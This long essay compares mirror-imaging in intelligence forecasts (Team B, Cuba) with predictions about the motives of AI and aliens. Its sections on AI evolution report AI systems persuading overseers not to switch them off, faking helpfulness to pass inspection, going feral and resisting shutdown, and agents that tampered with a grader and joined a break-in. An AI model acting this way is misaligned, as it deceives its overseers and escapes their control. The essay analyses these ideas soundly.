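In 1976 the CIA's director, George Bush, commissioned outsiders to write alternative assessments of the Soviet threat from the same data the agencies used for their official estimates. The historian Richard Pipes led Team B, which examined Soviet aims. Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), called mirror-imaging "perhaps the single gravest cause" of the official estimates' misunderstanding of those aims.

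Team B argued that satellites and listening devices show what weapons a country has but reveal little about what they are for. Analysts have to assume some purpose to make sense of the weapons, and if they don't state the assumption, they usually take it from their own society. Americans, living in a commercial country long protected by oceans, saw war as an aberration and nuclear war as mutual suicide. So they assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack and would then prefer to spend more on civilians. Team B instead read Soviet military doctrine, which treated war as an instrument of politics. It concluded that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, sought military superiority, and ultimately aimed at global domination.

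The argument about unstated assumptions is good, and it fits the Cuban case well. Team B could also point to real errors. In 1964 the official analysts saw no reason to believe the Soviet Union wanted to match the American number of intercontinental missiles, but within a few years they conceded that it might.

Its own forecasts were another matter:

- **Bombers.** Team B expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. The journalist Fareed Zakaria later put the actual number in 1984 at 235.
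- **Military spending.** Team B described an intense and continuing build-up, with a threat that might peak between 1980 and 1983. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had barely grown since 1976.
- **Submarines.** The Soviet Union was investing heavily in ways of detecting American submarines without using sound. Team B had no evidence of a working system, which it found "difficult to understand" given the investment. It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one.

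Raymond Garthoff, a scholar of Soviet policy, reviewed the exercise after the government had declassified most of the records and concluded that "virtually all of Team B's criticisms... proved to be wrong" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B*).

The exercise's design helps explain its result. Team B had to determine whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the official estimates said. The organisers deliberately chose members who saw the Soviet threat as more serious than the official analysts did, and gave them twelve weeks. In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, the Senate Intelligence Committee later judged that an outside review was legitimate and some of the criticisms were valid, but that the team represented only one segment of opinion.

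Evidence that Soviet leaders didn't think like Americans would also not show what they did think. Team B chose the most threatening reading of Soviet doctrine and played down the Soviet fear of attack, even though such a fear seems to have driven Khrushchev in 1962. *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, a defence of the exercise written ten years later, cites the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, as a sign that American thinking had moved on from mutual destruction. Asked about preparing to win a nuclear war, Weinberger had answered that anyone in his position who didn't prepare to prevail deserved to be impeached. But his answer also shows the problem with Team B's reading, because Soviet leaders, like Weinberger, could have prepared to win a war without wanting one.

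Team B's diagnosis has held up better than its forecasts. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, reprinted parts of Team B's report in *From the Archives* (2025) and credited the report with exposing the pitfalls of mirror-imaging.

### Remedies

Heuer advises analysts to list their assumptions and ask which ones their conclusion depends on most, what could make each one out of date, and whether they can disprove it. Smith thinks this might have helped in 1962. Someone who wrote down "Moscow knows how angry Americans are about Castro" might have asked how anyone knew, and the United States might then have told the Soviets explicitly how angry Americans were. Smith admits it is debatable whether this would have changed the forecast. The main weakness of this method is that people tend not to list assumptions that seem obvious to them.

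**Role-play and red teams.** Heuer distinguishes role-play, in which several people act out different parts and respond to each other, from simply imagining how a foreign leader would react, which analysts do anyway. He says a useful game can take a single day. A red team plays the enemy over a longer period. Kent was sceptical of red teams. He described an intelligence service that set up an imitation Kremlin staff, including some former Communists. They soon produced impeccable Marxist solutions to Soviet problems, to which Stalin or Khrushchev "would not have given the time of day". The players had replaced their own Western reactions with a stereotype of a Communist.

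Heuer's example of a devil's advocate is more convincing. The head of an American facility overseas asks a few people to plan a terrorist attack on it. They don't need to understand terrorists very well to find an unguarded gate. The method works better for finding out what an opponent could do than what it wants.

Jeremiah recommended that the agencies consult outside specialists more systematically, and bring in experts on the process of analysis at moments such as a change of government. Team B had made a similar proposal in a separate memorandum, *Recommendations of Team "B"* by Pipes, Van Cleave and colleagues, and had also asked for another adversary team perhaps every second year, with new members each time. Outsiders can share the insiders' assumptions, though. Best quotes a respected scholar who wrote after the 1998 election that the BJP was unlikely to antagonise the United States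 "by going openly nuclear". In a different arrangement that Heuer describes, three analysts who worked on other countries reviewed each report. They knew less about the subject, but he says this made them better at noticing hidden assumptions.

Heuer's own method, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, is the most elaborate. The analyst lists every reasonable explanation, then makes a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst then judges whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. Evidence that fits all the explanations equally well doesn't help the analyst choose between them. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

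The Cuban case shows how this could help. Suppose one explanation is that the Soviet Union was only protecting Castro, and the other is that it was preparing to install nuclear missiles. The anti-aircraft missiles arriving in Cuba seem to support the first, but they would also keep spy planes away from nuclear missile sites, so they fit both. The telegram of 18 September mentions that such weapons could hide later developments. The table would show that the anti-aircraft missiles were much weaker evidence for the first explanation than they seemed.

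Past Soviet caution is harder to place in the table. It counts against nuclear missiles only if deploying them looked reckless to Khrushchev. An analyst who judges this by how reckless it looks from Washington is mirror-imaging again, despite using the table.

Controlled trials of the method have been disappointing. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a problem whose correct probabilities could be calculated. The analysts trained in the method didn't follow all of its steps. The study found mixed evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and some evidence that it made judgements less consistent and less accurate. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence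 Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, found that analysts who used the method were slightly less accurate than those who didn't. Adjusting the analysts' probabilities so that they added up properly, and then combining several analysts' answers, improved accuracy substantially.

Neither trial tested mirror-imaging directly, since the analysts didn't have to guess a foreign leader's motives, so the method might still help with that. Smith concludes from the Cuban case that being aware of mental traps is not enough and that analysts must use some structured technique. But these results give little reason to expect that the best-known technique will solve the problem.

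### What carries over to non-human minds

Kent listed four conditions that make a foreign leader fairly predictable: the leader is sane, can't make the decision alone on a whim, knows the country's traditions and interests, and is well informed. An alien or an AI might meet none of them, and the first is hard to define for a mind that was never human. The last is easier to apply. Khrushchev was badly informed about the American mood, and an AI could also act on a false belief about its situation. A forecaster should therefore ask what it knows as well as what it wants.

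Analysts could also study what their subjects said. The BJP's manifesto was a good guide to what the party would do, while Soviet doctrine misled Team B. People wrote both, and the analysts understood what a promise or a threat was. Nobody has such statements from aliens. Language models can produce as many as anyone wants, but a model's statements about its fears are poor evidence of what it will do.

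Team B mistakenly treated the Soviet leaders' lack of American motives as evidence of ruthlessness. People could easily make the same mistake about an AI because it lacks human motives.

Analysts also found out, sometimes quickly, that they were wrong. The photographs of Cuba came 25 days after the estimate, and India's first test came 28 days after the CIA's paper on the BJP. Heuer warns that even this feedback is limited, since analysts often can't tell whether a correct forecast was correct for the reasons they gave. No event has yet corrected a forecast about aliens. Researchers can put the same AI system in the same situation hundreds of times and count its responses, which Kent could never do with Khrushchev.

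## Which human motives come from natural selection and which from scarcity

Kent's analysts and Khrushchev judged risk differently, but they all got hungry, feared death and cared what their colleagues thought of them. A forecaster can't assume that an alien or an AI shares even these traits. To avoid mirror-imaging, the forecaster has to estimate q, the chance that another mind resembles ours, separately for each motive, and the best guide is what produces that motive in people. Forecasts of conflict mostly rely on two causes, scarcity and natural selection, the process by which heritable traits spread because their bearers leave more offspring or copies. The two are easy to confuse because human ancestors evolved under scarcity for most of their history.

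### From three conditions to a drive

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out what natural selection requires. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper on whether AI will evolve selfish motives, quote his three conditions, which come to this:

1. Individuals in a population differ in their bodies or behaviour.
2. Those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce.
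3. Parents pass the differences on, so that the offspring of successful parents tend to succeed too.

Suppose that 10% of a herd of grazing animals bolt at any rustle in the grass, and the rest keep eating. The jumpy animals miss some meals, but lions catch fewer of them, and on average each leaves 1.1 surviving offspring for every one that a calm animal leaves. If calves take after their parents, the ratio of jumpy to calm animals starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. After 50 generations it is about 13 to 1, so 93% of the herd is jumpy. If calves didn't take after their parents, 10% of each new generation would be jumpy.

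A herd animal runs from lions without wanting descendants or knowing that lions affect how many it will have. Its urge to run stands in for natural selection. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) calls such stand-ins vicarious selectors, a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry, whereas natural selection alone would kill the animals that ate it. Vicarious selectors can be wrong, since some sweet fruit is poisonous. People feel them as desires for things like sugar, sex and safety, and hardly anyone wants to maximise the number of their descendants.

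Natural selection spreads a fear of death much as it spreads jumpiness, but only as far as the fear helps reproduction. Boudry and Friederich mention exceptions such as social insects that die defending the hive and parents who risk their lives for their young. Selection favors drives to mate even more directly. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, cites an estimate that these killings account for a quarter of cub deaths. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear, because males carrying it would father fewer cubs.

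The drives for status and accumulation need scarcity as well as natural selection. Jumpy animals take nothing from the calm ones in their herd, and their share of the herd would grow even if there were enough grass for all. A drive to push others aside spreads only where one animal's meal or mate leaves another without. When food runs short in a group, the dominant animals eat first, and Heylighen traces the human pursuit of wealth, power and rank to this. Storing food helps for a similar reason, because an animal with a reserve can live through a winter that kills its neighbours. People can want rank and reserves even in a year of plenty because their ancestors lived through shortages.

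Even under natural selection, having more size, strength or resources isn't always better. Hendrycks notes that elephants evolve to be much smaller and weaker in places without predators. A parent may also leave more descendants by giving resources to its young than by keeping the resources for itself.

### Sorting the motives

Natural selection shaped the capacity for nearly every human motive, so it is more useful to ask what a motive depends on than whether it evolved. We can then ask what another mind would need to have the same motive for the same reason.

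| Human motives | What they depend on in people | What another mind would need |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger, thirst, warmth, rest | A body that fails without constant upkeep | Parts that run down, and something in the mind that responds when they do |
| Sexual desire, jealousy, care for one's children | Ancestors who competed for mates and raised young | Descent from parents that competed in the same way |
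| Status, revenge, fairness | Ancestors who dealt with the same companions for years | A long history of dealing with others who remember |
| Preoccupation with food or money, hoarding | A shortage now | A shortage, and a goal that it threatens |

The motives that maintain the body can mostly be satisfied. A hungry person stops wanting food after a good meal, and a cold person stops wanting more heat once warm.

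The motives around reproduction evolved because they led people to have descendants, but such motives can become poor proxies for that outcome. Boudry and Friederich point out that in country after country, birth rates fell after infant deaths dropped sharply. If people had been pursuing descendants for their own sake, richer societies would have had more children than poorer ones.

Revenge makes sense among people who meet again, because someone known to hit back is risky to rob. A sense of fairness also makes sense among them, because it helps people keep partners who could go elsewhere. A mind that had never had companions would have no history of such dealings and might treat an injury as just a change in its circumstances, though it could still destroy whoever had injured it if they stood in its way.

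### What shortage does to people

If hoarding and preoccupation depend on a present shortage, they should come and go with it. *The Biology of Human Starvation* (1950) describes the most thorough test, which the physiologist Ancel Keys and his colleagues at the University of Minnesota began in late 1944. They studied 36 young men, conscientious objectors who had volunteered to go hungry so that doctors could learn how to feed starving civilians after the war. The men ate normally for three months, then got about half as much food for 24 weeks while keeping up a routine of work and long walks. They lost roughly a quarter of their weight.

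The men in the Minnesota Starvation Experiment thought and dreamed about food, read cookbooks for pleasure and made their small meals last as long as they could. They became irritable and withdrawn, and most lost interest in sex. Some began to collect things they had no use for, such as old books and second-hand clothes. When food became plentiful again, many ate enormous amounts without feeling full. In interviews nearly sixty years later, surviving participants said they had taken from two months to two years to recover.

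Shortage made some men acquisitive who had not been so before, and the effect took time to wear off. But it did this by strengthening one evolved system and weakening others. A computer has no hunger to strengthen, and a fall in its power supply would not by itself make it collect anything. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers fixed each man's ration, so it can't show whether hungry people fight each other for food.

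Later psychologists asked whether milder shortages change how people think. In *Some Consequences of Having Too Little* (2012), Anuj Shah, Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir had people play games in which some got many turns and others few. Players with few turns concentrated harder on the current round and borrowed too heavily from later ones. In *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (2013), Anandi Mani and colleagues reported that sugarcane farmers in southern India did worse on reasoning tests before the harvest, when money was short, than after it.

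Michael O'Donnell and colleagues (2021) then reran 20 experiments chosen from papers that cited one of the field's founding studies, on topics including sensitivity to pain, the division of resources and materialism. Some effects replicated strongly and others failed to replicate, and the team declined to give a single success rate for such a mixed field. Their findings don't cast doubt on the Minnesota results, because prompting a student to think about scarcity is very different from half a year of hunger. They do weaken the broader idea that a mere feeling of scarcity reliably changes what people want. That idea would have been the easiest to apply to other minds, since it seemed to require little more than the feeling itself.

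Rivalry doesn't come only from shortages that more wealth could end. The economist Fred Hirsch gave the best-known explanation in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Growth can supply everyone with goods such as bread and shoes, but not with what he called positional goods, whose value depends on how few people have them or on where their owner ranks. Suppose a lake has room for 20 houses and 100 families want one. If every family's income triples, 80 of them still go without, and the main result is that the houses cost more. Growth also can't give everyone the most senior job in a firm, because one person can rise in a ranking only if someone else falls.

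An alien or an AI would compete with humans for status only if it wanted a place in the same ranking, so an AI that didn't care about admiration would not compete. People could still give it a goal that depends on rank. If ten companies each told an AI to make them the largest firm in the same market, at least nine of the AIs would fail, however much electricity they had.

### Whether survival has to matter to a machine

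Di Paolo, who holds that nothing is at stake for a chatbot in what it says, told Quanta Magazine that a machine would need a body in order to care about its own survival. He uses "body" to mean a set of parts that depend on each other and on exchanges with the outside, with no guarantee that the whole will hold together. He imagines a robot that loses any skill it doesn't practise and overheats when it practises too much. If asked to do a job, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow, because it would put its own existence before its owner's wishes. On this view, Hinton is wrong to treat survival as a subgoal that an AI could work out for itself, because a system cares about survival only if survival is its core goal.

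Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, reaches a similar position. He too starts from the way living things rebuild themselves, which biologists call autopoiesis, and he thinks all value begins with the difference between what helps this process and what threatens it. Even a cell membrane lets food in and keeps poison out. An AI system produces answers rather than itself, and it takes its goals from its users. If the electricity failed, he says, it would simply stop, since the data centre's staff look after the supply. He concludes that we needn't worry about AI systems wanting to enslave or exterminate humanity.

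Viruses are a good test of this conclusion. A virus has no metabolism and relies on the cell it infects to build its parts. By Heylighen's standard nothing matters to it, yet smallpox killed people for centuries. A harmless example is a robot vacuum cleaner, which drives back to its charger when its battery runs low. Engineers could attach far more elaborate behaviour to the same kind of trigger. An agent with orders to keep a website running for a year might rent a second server in case the first one failed. It would be protecting its own operation because the task required it, without fearing its own end.

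Di Paolo could correctly reply that none of these systems cares about anything. But step 1 doesn't require caring, and Heylighen's conclusion needs the further premise that only systems that care will take things from others. The virus is a counterexample to that premise. Whether agents with all sorts of tasks would protect themselves like the website agent is a separate question, about instrumental convergence.

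The argument does support a narrower claim, that there is little reason to expect a machine to dread death if nobody built it to maintain itself. An animal's concern for itself affects everything it does, while the website agent's would last only as long as the website mattered.

A machine without a body would not necessarily be moderate. The bodily needs that give people their drives also limit those drives, since people stop working when they are tired and stop eating when they are full. Heylighen stresses that human values are many and often inconsistent, and that taking one to an extreme tends to conflict with the others. He thinks language models pick up a similar mixture of values from human writing. A system with neither a body nor this mixture would not fear death, but it would also have nothing to limit how far it pursued its goals.

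### Breeding and going feral

If AI evolves, today's systems may not be a guide to later ones. In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would one day rule the world. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has made the most careful case that natural selection will act on AI and make it selfish.

Hendrycks argues that AI already meets Lewontin's conditions. Systems differ from one another, and will differ more as firms and armies adapt them to their own purposes. New systems resemble old ones because developers modify earlier versions or reuse their data and designs. Some systems also spread faster than others. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and a competitor tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent can do everything the first can, plus a few profitable things the first can't. It wins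 business, other companies copy it, and the process repeats with the copies. Agents that persuade their overseers not to switch them off also last longer. A human generation takes decades, but AI generations could be very short, so a great deal of selection could happen in a few years.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" for any behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. He includes an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless. This definition makes his conclusion easier to reach but less frightening, since a power loom would also qualify. Unlike those who fear a single relentless maximiser, he thinks an AI obsessed with making paperclips would lose out to rivals without the obsession. He expects something closer to an invasive species that gradually displaces humans.

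Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, pass on their temperaments and leave different numbers of puppies. Most breeds became meek because owners killed the dogs that attacked people or kept them from breeding. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, and the tendency to produce ruthless creatures comes from blind selection, where no one is choosing. Boudry and Friederich say that Hendrycks uses the broad meaning of natural selection, which includes breeding, to show that it applies to AI, and then uses the narrow one, blind selection, to predict what it will produce.

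They argue that domestication, which biologists usually define by human control over reproduction, is the better comparison, because developers decide which systems to train, release and retire. Competition between developers needn't undermine this control. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash. They also admit that domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people have bred fighting dogs and an army could breed lethal machines.

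Hendrycks had anticipated part of this reply. He wrote that breeders under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices hardly differ from natural selection. The dispute then depends on which faults buyers can see. Buyers can tell when a dog bites or an aeroplane crashes, but an AI that cuts corners out of sight may look like the better product.

Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that hides its selfishness to pass inspection, and object that it would have to be selfish already, which makes the argument circular. That is a fair reply to stories about cunning machines, but selection can reward a false appearance without any cunning. If systems differ in how much better they look than they are, and developers keep the ones that look best, the gap will tend to widen. Heylighen gives a similar example. People select chatbots that please them, and some chatbots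 have encouraged users' delusions. Human choice produced this trait, though nobody wanted it and it is the opposite of a lust for power.

Domestication has also left much of animals' wild instinct in place. Boudry (2025) observes in *The Selfish Machine* that cattle and pigs still fight fiercely at slaughter after thousands of years of breeding. This is less worrying for AI than it sounds, because livestock inherited their fear from wild ancestors, which AI systems don't have.

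Müller, Steels and Szathmáry have since criticized the comparison with livestock in *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises without them. They object that farmers select for milk or fur, which has no effect on whether the farmer stays in charge, while developers select AI for intelligence, which is what gives humans control over other species. They also note that anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers adjusted during training.

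Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have grown vastly stronger without becoming harder to control. This is a weak example because a chess program can act only on a chessboard. He is more convincing when he argues that the thousands of people using open models are still breeders, like those who bred dogs and crops, and that because their tastes differ, they are unlikely to push every model towards the same selfish type.

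Both sides agree that selection without breeders could produce competitive behavior. In a program called Tierra, digital organisms copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, with no human choosing among them, and they evolved parasites, deception and arms races. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems could go feral in the same way. If systems copied themselves with some variation and without supervision, and competed for computing time and money, they might come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich add that very intelligent systems might instead plan their own successors, which also wouldn't be blind selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models that case as a directed walk through a tree of possible programs, and assumes that humans will, at least at first, decide which lineages get computing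 power.

By 2026 Boudry thought it plausible that some AI would eventually go feral, by accident or design. It would then be hard to eradicate, because every imperfect attempt would spare the copies best at evading it, as antibiotics spare resistant bacteria. He doesn't expect this to end the world, because computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades without a catastrophe, and tame AI systems could help hunt the feral ones. Müller and his colleagues are more worried. Their main recommendation, according to a release from HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, is that human control over the reproduction of AI must be central, absolute and complete.

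### A model of people and AI evolving together

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model the argument mathematically. Their unit is an AI instance, meaning a fixed amount of computing power running one copy of a model. Instances that share a heritable way of behaving form a lineage. In each cycle of training and release, an instance either uses all its resources to make more copies of itself (self-directed behaviour) or gives up a fraction c of its growth to provide a service to humans (aligned behaviour). "Aligned" describes only what the instance does, not what it wants.

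Now and then, with probability p in each cycle, a shared failure hits the whole lineage, such as a fault in its common software or a cut in its power. Instances survive if the lineage can restore itself or if people restore them. People restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how well they reward help. Let a be the lineage's capacity to restore itself, divided by people's capacity to restore it. If people offer no rewards apart from restoration, and s is above 1/2, the share of aligned behaviour that grows fastest in the long run is

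f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1),

or 0 if this is negative and 1 if it is above 1.

Suppose the chance of failure is 5% per cycle, helping reduces growth by 10%, people reward help with perfect accuracy (s = 1), and the lineage can't restore itself. The share of helping that maximizes long-run growth, f, is then 0.5. A lineage that never helped would grow fastest until the first failure and then vanish, while one that always helped would grow more slowly in every ordinary cycle. If s falls to 0.9, f falls to 0.38. If the lineage also acquires a fifth of people's capacity to restore it, f falls to 0.14, and at about a third, f reaches zero.

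Butler also supposed that machines would treat us kindly because they would depend on us. In this model, dependence isn't enough, because helpfulness spreads only if people direct their support to the systems that help them. If AI services instead make people richer and people then run more AI of every kind, the helpful lineage uses its own resources to produce a benefit that its rivals share.

Much of the result depends on the assumptions. Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI activity harms people, and that the harm grows as AI becomes more abundant relative to them, so they can't use the model to test whether there would be a conflict of interest. They also had no data to estimate how often a failure would wipe out every instance that nobody restored. If the chance were 5% per cycle, and a cycle lasted three months to a year, this would happen about once every 5 to 20 years. When they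 drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they thought illustrative, only 2.4% produced enough aligned behaviour for the human population to keep growing. Easier assumptions about four of the values raised this to 99.7%. They say that neither figure is a probability of human survival.

The model is more useful on domestication. Lo and Zhao add systems that only appear helpful and systems that escape human control, and let people penalise the growth of any system they judge to be self-directed. Suppose really helping slows a system's growth by 10%, faking help slows it by 15%, escaping slows it by 20%, and people misjudge one system in ten. Then real help spreads fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a system's copies. Below that range self-directed systems do best, and above it fakers do, because people sometimes penalise honest systems by mistake and fakers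 avoid that risk by giving up more growth.

Something like these variants may already exist. Lo and Zhao cite reports that the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in involved roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, and that many worked on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in the break-in.

People might succeed in breeding helpful systems and then stop selecting for helpfulness, restoring all systems alike after a failure. If helping reduces growth by 5% per AI generation and 50 AI generations fit into one human generation, the ratio of always-helpful to self-directed systems would fall to about 8% of its starting value within one human generation.

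## Predictions about extraterrestrial minds

If intelligent species live on other planets, they presumably evolved by natural selection, without breeders, so the history of dogs and cattle offers no reassurance about them. Nobody has ever observed an alien mind, but people were predicting what aliens would be like long before computers existed, and they often drew on what they saw around them. Physics Today's *Civilized Life in the Universe*, a review of a book by the historian George Basalla, lists Johannes Kepler, Christiaan Huygens and Percival Lowell among those who projected earthly culture onto extraterrestrials.

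### Whether they would think as we do

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought we could talk to aliens because they would think in ways similar to ours. *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (Minsky, 1985) starts from the limits on space, time and material that every problem-solver faces. His economics principle is that any intelligence must therefore develop symbols for objects, causes and goals, and ways to remember procedures that worked. Fifty features in a scene can combine in about a quadrillion ways, so a creature that didn't group features into objects would never see the same thing twice and could never learn from experience.

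Minsky's sparseness principle is that any search through possible ideas will come across the same simple ones early, because simple ideas are few and no similar ideas do the same job. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow tested this on Turing machines, imaginary computers that follow a short table of rules for reading and writing symbols. They went through the possible machines, starting with the simplest. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. A machine that counted in some different way would be far more complicated, so Minsky concluded that an evolving mind would find ordinary counting first.

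Arithmetic can't be altered slightly. If 139 and 145 were the same number, 6 would equal 0 and 4 plus 5 would equal 3, so arithmetic would no longer work for keeping track of sheep.

Minsky called his own arguments very weak. Turing's notation affects which machines count as simple, and another notation might put other behaviours first. Arithmetic is also the only idea Minsky works out in detail, though he suspects that objects, causes and goals are similar.

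The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, by contrast, expected alien science to differ from ours. His *Extraterrestrial Science* argues that science arises from the interaction between nature and the beings who study it, so their bodies, senses and societies matter as much as nature does. In *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science*, Rescher (1987) accepts that aliens would study the same world as we do but expects them to ask about different parts of it, with different concepts. Intelligent beings might also never develop science. More recently, *Do aliens do physics?*, by the physicist Daniel Whiteson (2026), suggests that aliens might understand time and causality differently, or build technology without theories to explain it.

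The two positions are more compatible than they seem. Minsky's case is strongest for counting, and Rescher's is strongest for fields like particle physics, which people developed over centuries through many choices about what to study. For example, a blind species living under ice might count its young as we do but have no astronomy.

Neither position implies much about conflict. Minsky expects us to be able to converse with aliens only if they "are motivated to cooperate", and enemies can share arithmetic while fighting over resources. He also concedes that his argument may apply only to early stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival, communication and controlling more of the physical world. He assumes those concerns rather than deriving them from his two principles. His argument bears mainly on step 4, because he thinks shared ideas such as utility would let us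 discuss trade. If Rescher is right, reaching a bargain would be harder even with aliens who wanted one.

### Warnings and reassurances

The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known warning in a 2010 television series. He suggested that aliens might have used up their planet's resources and be roaming in huge ships, looking for planets to conquer and colonise. He compared a visit from them to Columbus's arrival in America, which went badly for the people already there, and said we need only look at ourselves to see how intelligent life might turn into something we wouldn't want to meet. The geographer Jared Diamond made a similar comparison in 1999, based on how people have treated newly discovered peoples and apes.

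Predicting that aliens would compete with us for resources is mirror-imaging. The idea works better as a reason for caution, because that requires only that some aliens might compete with us.

Many astronomers have instead predicted that aliens would be peaceful. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998), an economist's study of how colonists would spread between stars, quotes a 1983 argument by the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves soon after inventing apocalyptic weapons, so those that last long enough to colonise much of the galaxy will be peaceful. The science fiction writer David Brin writes in *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* that official Soviet doctrine held that any advanced aliens would be altruistic and socialist.

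Sagan and Newman's argument doesn't depend on aliens resembling us, but it supports less than they wanted. In *SETI and Altruism* (Centauri Dreams, 2020), the science writer Keith Cooper points out that a civilisation could be at peace with itself but malevolent towards life elsewhere, or could keep the peace through dictatorship. Evolution favours helping relatives and those who can return the help, but aliens aren't our relatives and might wait centuries for a reply. Robin Hanson, answering Brin, compares aliens to academics who are cordial to their equals but unfair to rivals who can't retaliate.

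The anthropologist Jerome Barkow, in another reply to Brin, asks how a species' past would shape its motives. If its ancestors became intelligent while competing with a second intelligent species, it might have evolved an automatic hostility to any other. If its young hatched alone and nobody knew whose they were, it could hardly develop a hereditary ruling class. Both histories are possible, but we don't know which is more common, or whether either has ever happened.

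### Why one expander in a thousand could matter most

Hanson argues that any aliens who visit are likely to be expansionist, whatever most aliens are like. Suppose a thousand civilisations arise in one region of the universe, and 999 of them never spread beyond a sphere ten light years in radius. The other spreads at half the speed of light. After a million years, its sphere has a radius of 500,000 light years and more than 100 billion times the combined volume of the others. If another species in that region then gets a visit, it will almost certainly be from the expanding civilisation.

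Alien visitors would not be typical of aliens, just as the people who ring a doorbell, many of them selling something, are not typical of their town. We could infer very little about the average alien from the visitors, or about the visitors from the average alien. The argument therefore works even if q, the chance that another mind resembles ours, is tiny.

The argument requires that at least one civilisation expands. If each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, the chance that any does is about 1% among ten civilisations, 63% among a thousand and over 99.9% among ten thousand. The argument also applies only to visits, since a radio message could come from a civilisation that never travels, and human explorers could find such a civilisation at home.

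In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate how common expanding aliens are. They call aliens loud if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they control, and quiet otherwise. Their evidence is the date at which humans appeared. If intelligent life has to get through n very unlikely steps, the chance that a planet has produced it grows as the n-th power of the time available. With n = 6, their middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Many small stars will far outlast the Sun, so most intelligent life should appear long after now. Hanson and colleagues explain why we are so early by proposing that loud aliens are filling the universe, so other intelligent life can only appear in places they haven't yet reached.

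They fit the model to Earth's history and our empty sky, and estimate that loud aliens already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that we could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If quiet civilisations last a million years on average and one in a thousand turns loud, the model implies that there is only about one other quiet civilisation in all the places and times we could now be seeing.

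These figures come from a model fitted without any observations of aliens. Planets of small stars might be uninhabitable, which would make the date of our appearance less surprising. The model also assumes that expansion is easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions that assumption, arguing that automated industry could spread between stars without giving off much energy. Searches have found no strong evidence of civilisations using energy on the scale of a galaxy, but that doesn't rule out quiet expansion.

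### Competition among the colonists

The doorbell argument covers only who would visit. Hanson uses natural selection among the colonists to predict how visitors would behave. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* models colonists who land at a star, build up resources, and then launch ships, many of which fail on the way. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary, that each colony decides for itself, and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so whoever arrives first gets it.

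If a colony launches N ships and one in A survives the journey, the colony founds N/A new colonies on average. If N/A is greater than 1 at the front of the expansion, some colonists could launch a little sooner, with fewer ships, and still leave at least one successor each. Their descendants would pull ahead, claim the empty stars and become the new front. This can go on until N/A falls to 1, when nobody can go faster without dying out.

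Suppose stars are 20 light years apart and ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light, so each journey takes 200 years. Patient colonists stay 1,000 years at each star and hasty ones stay 500. After 84,000 years the patient colonists have advanced 1,400 light years and the hasty ones 2,400. The hasty colonists now reach every new star first, even if they were a small minority at the start and nobody then valued haste.

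Colonists selected for speed would not necessarily use up everything they reach. Hanson's model predicts that they would be too hurried for slow mining projects and that few would stay far behind the colonization front. The front could leave behind large quiet regions with plenty of unused resources, and perhaps a few untouched places like our solar system.

The argument weakens if any of its assumptions fails. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says the result depends on how strongly the colonists coordinate. A civilisation that could bind its colonies to a speed limit before they left might keep the values it started with. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe fast, adds that selection needs many generations. The hasty colonists above went through 120 generations, but *Space races* describes long-range settlement that takes very few.

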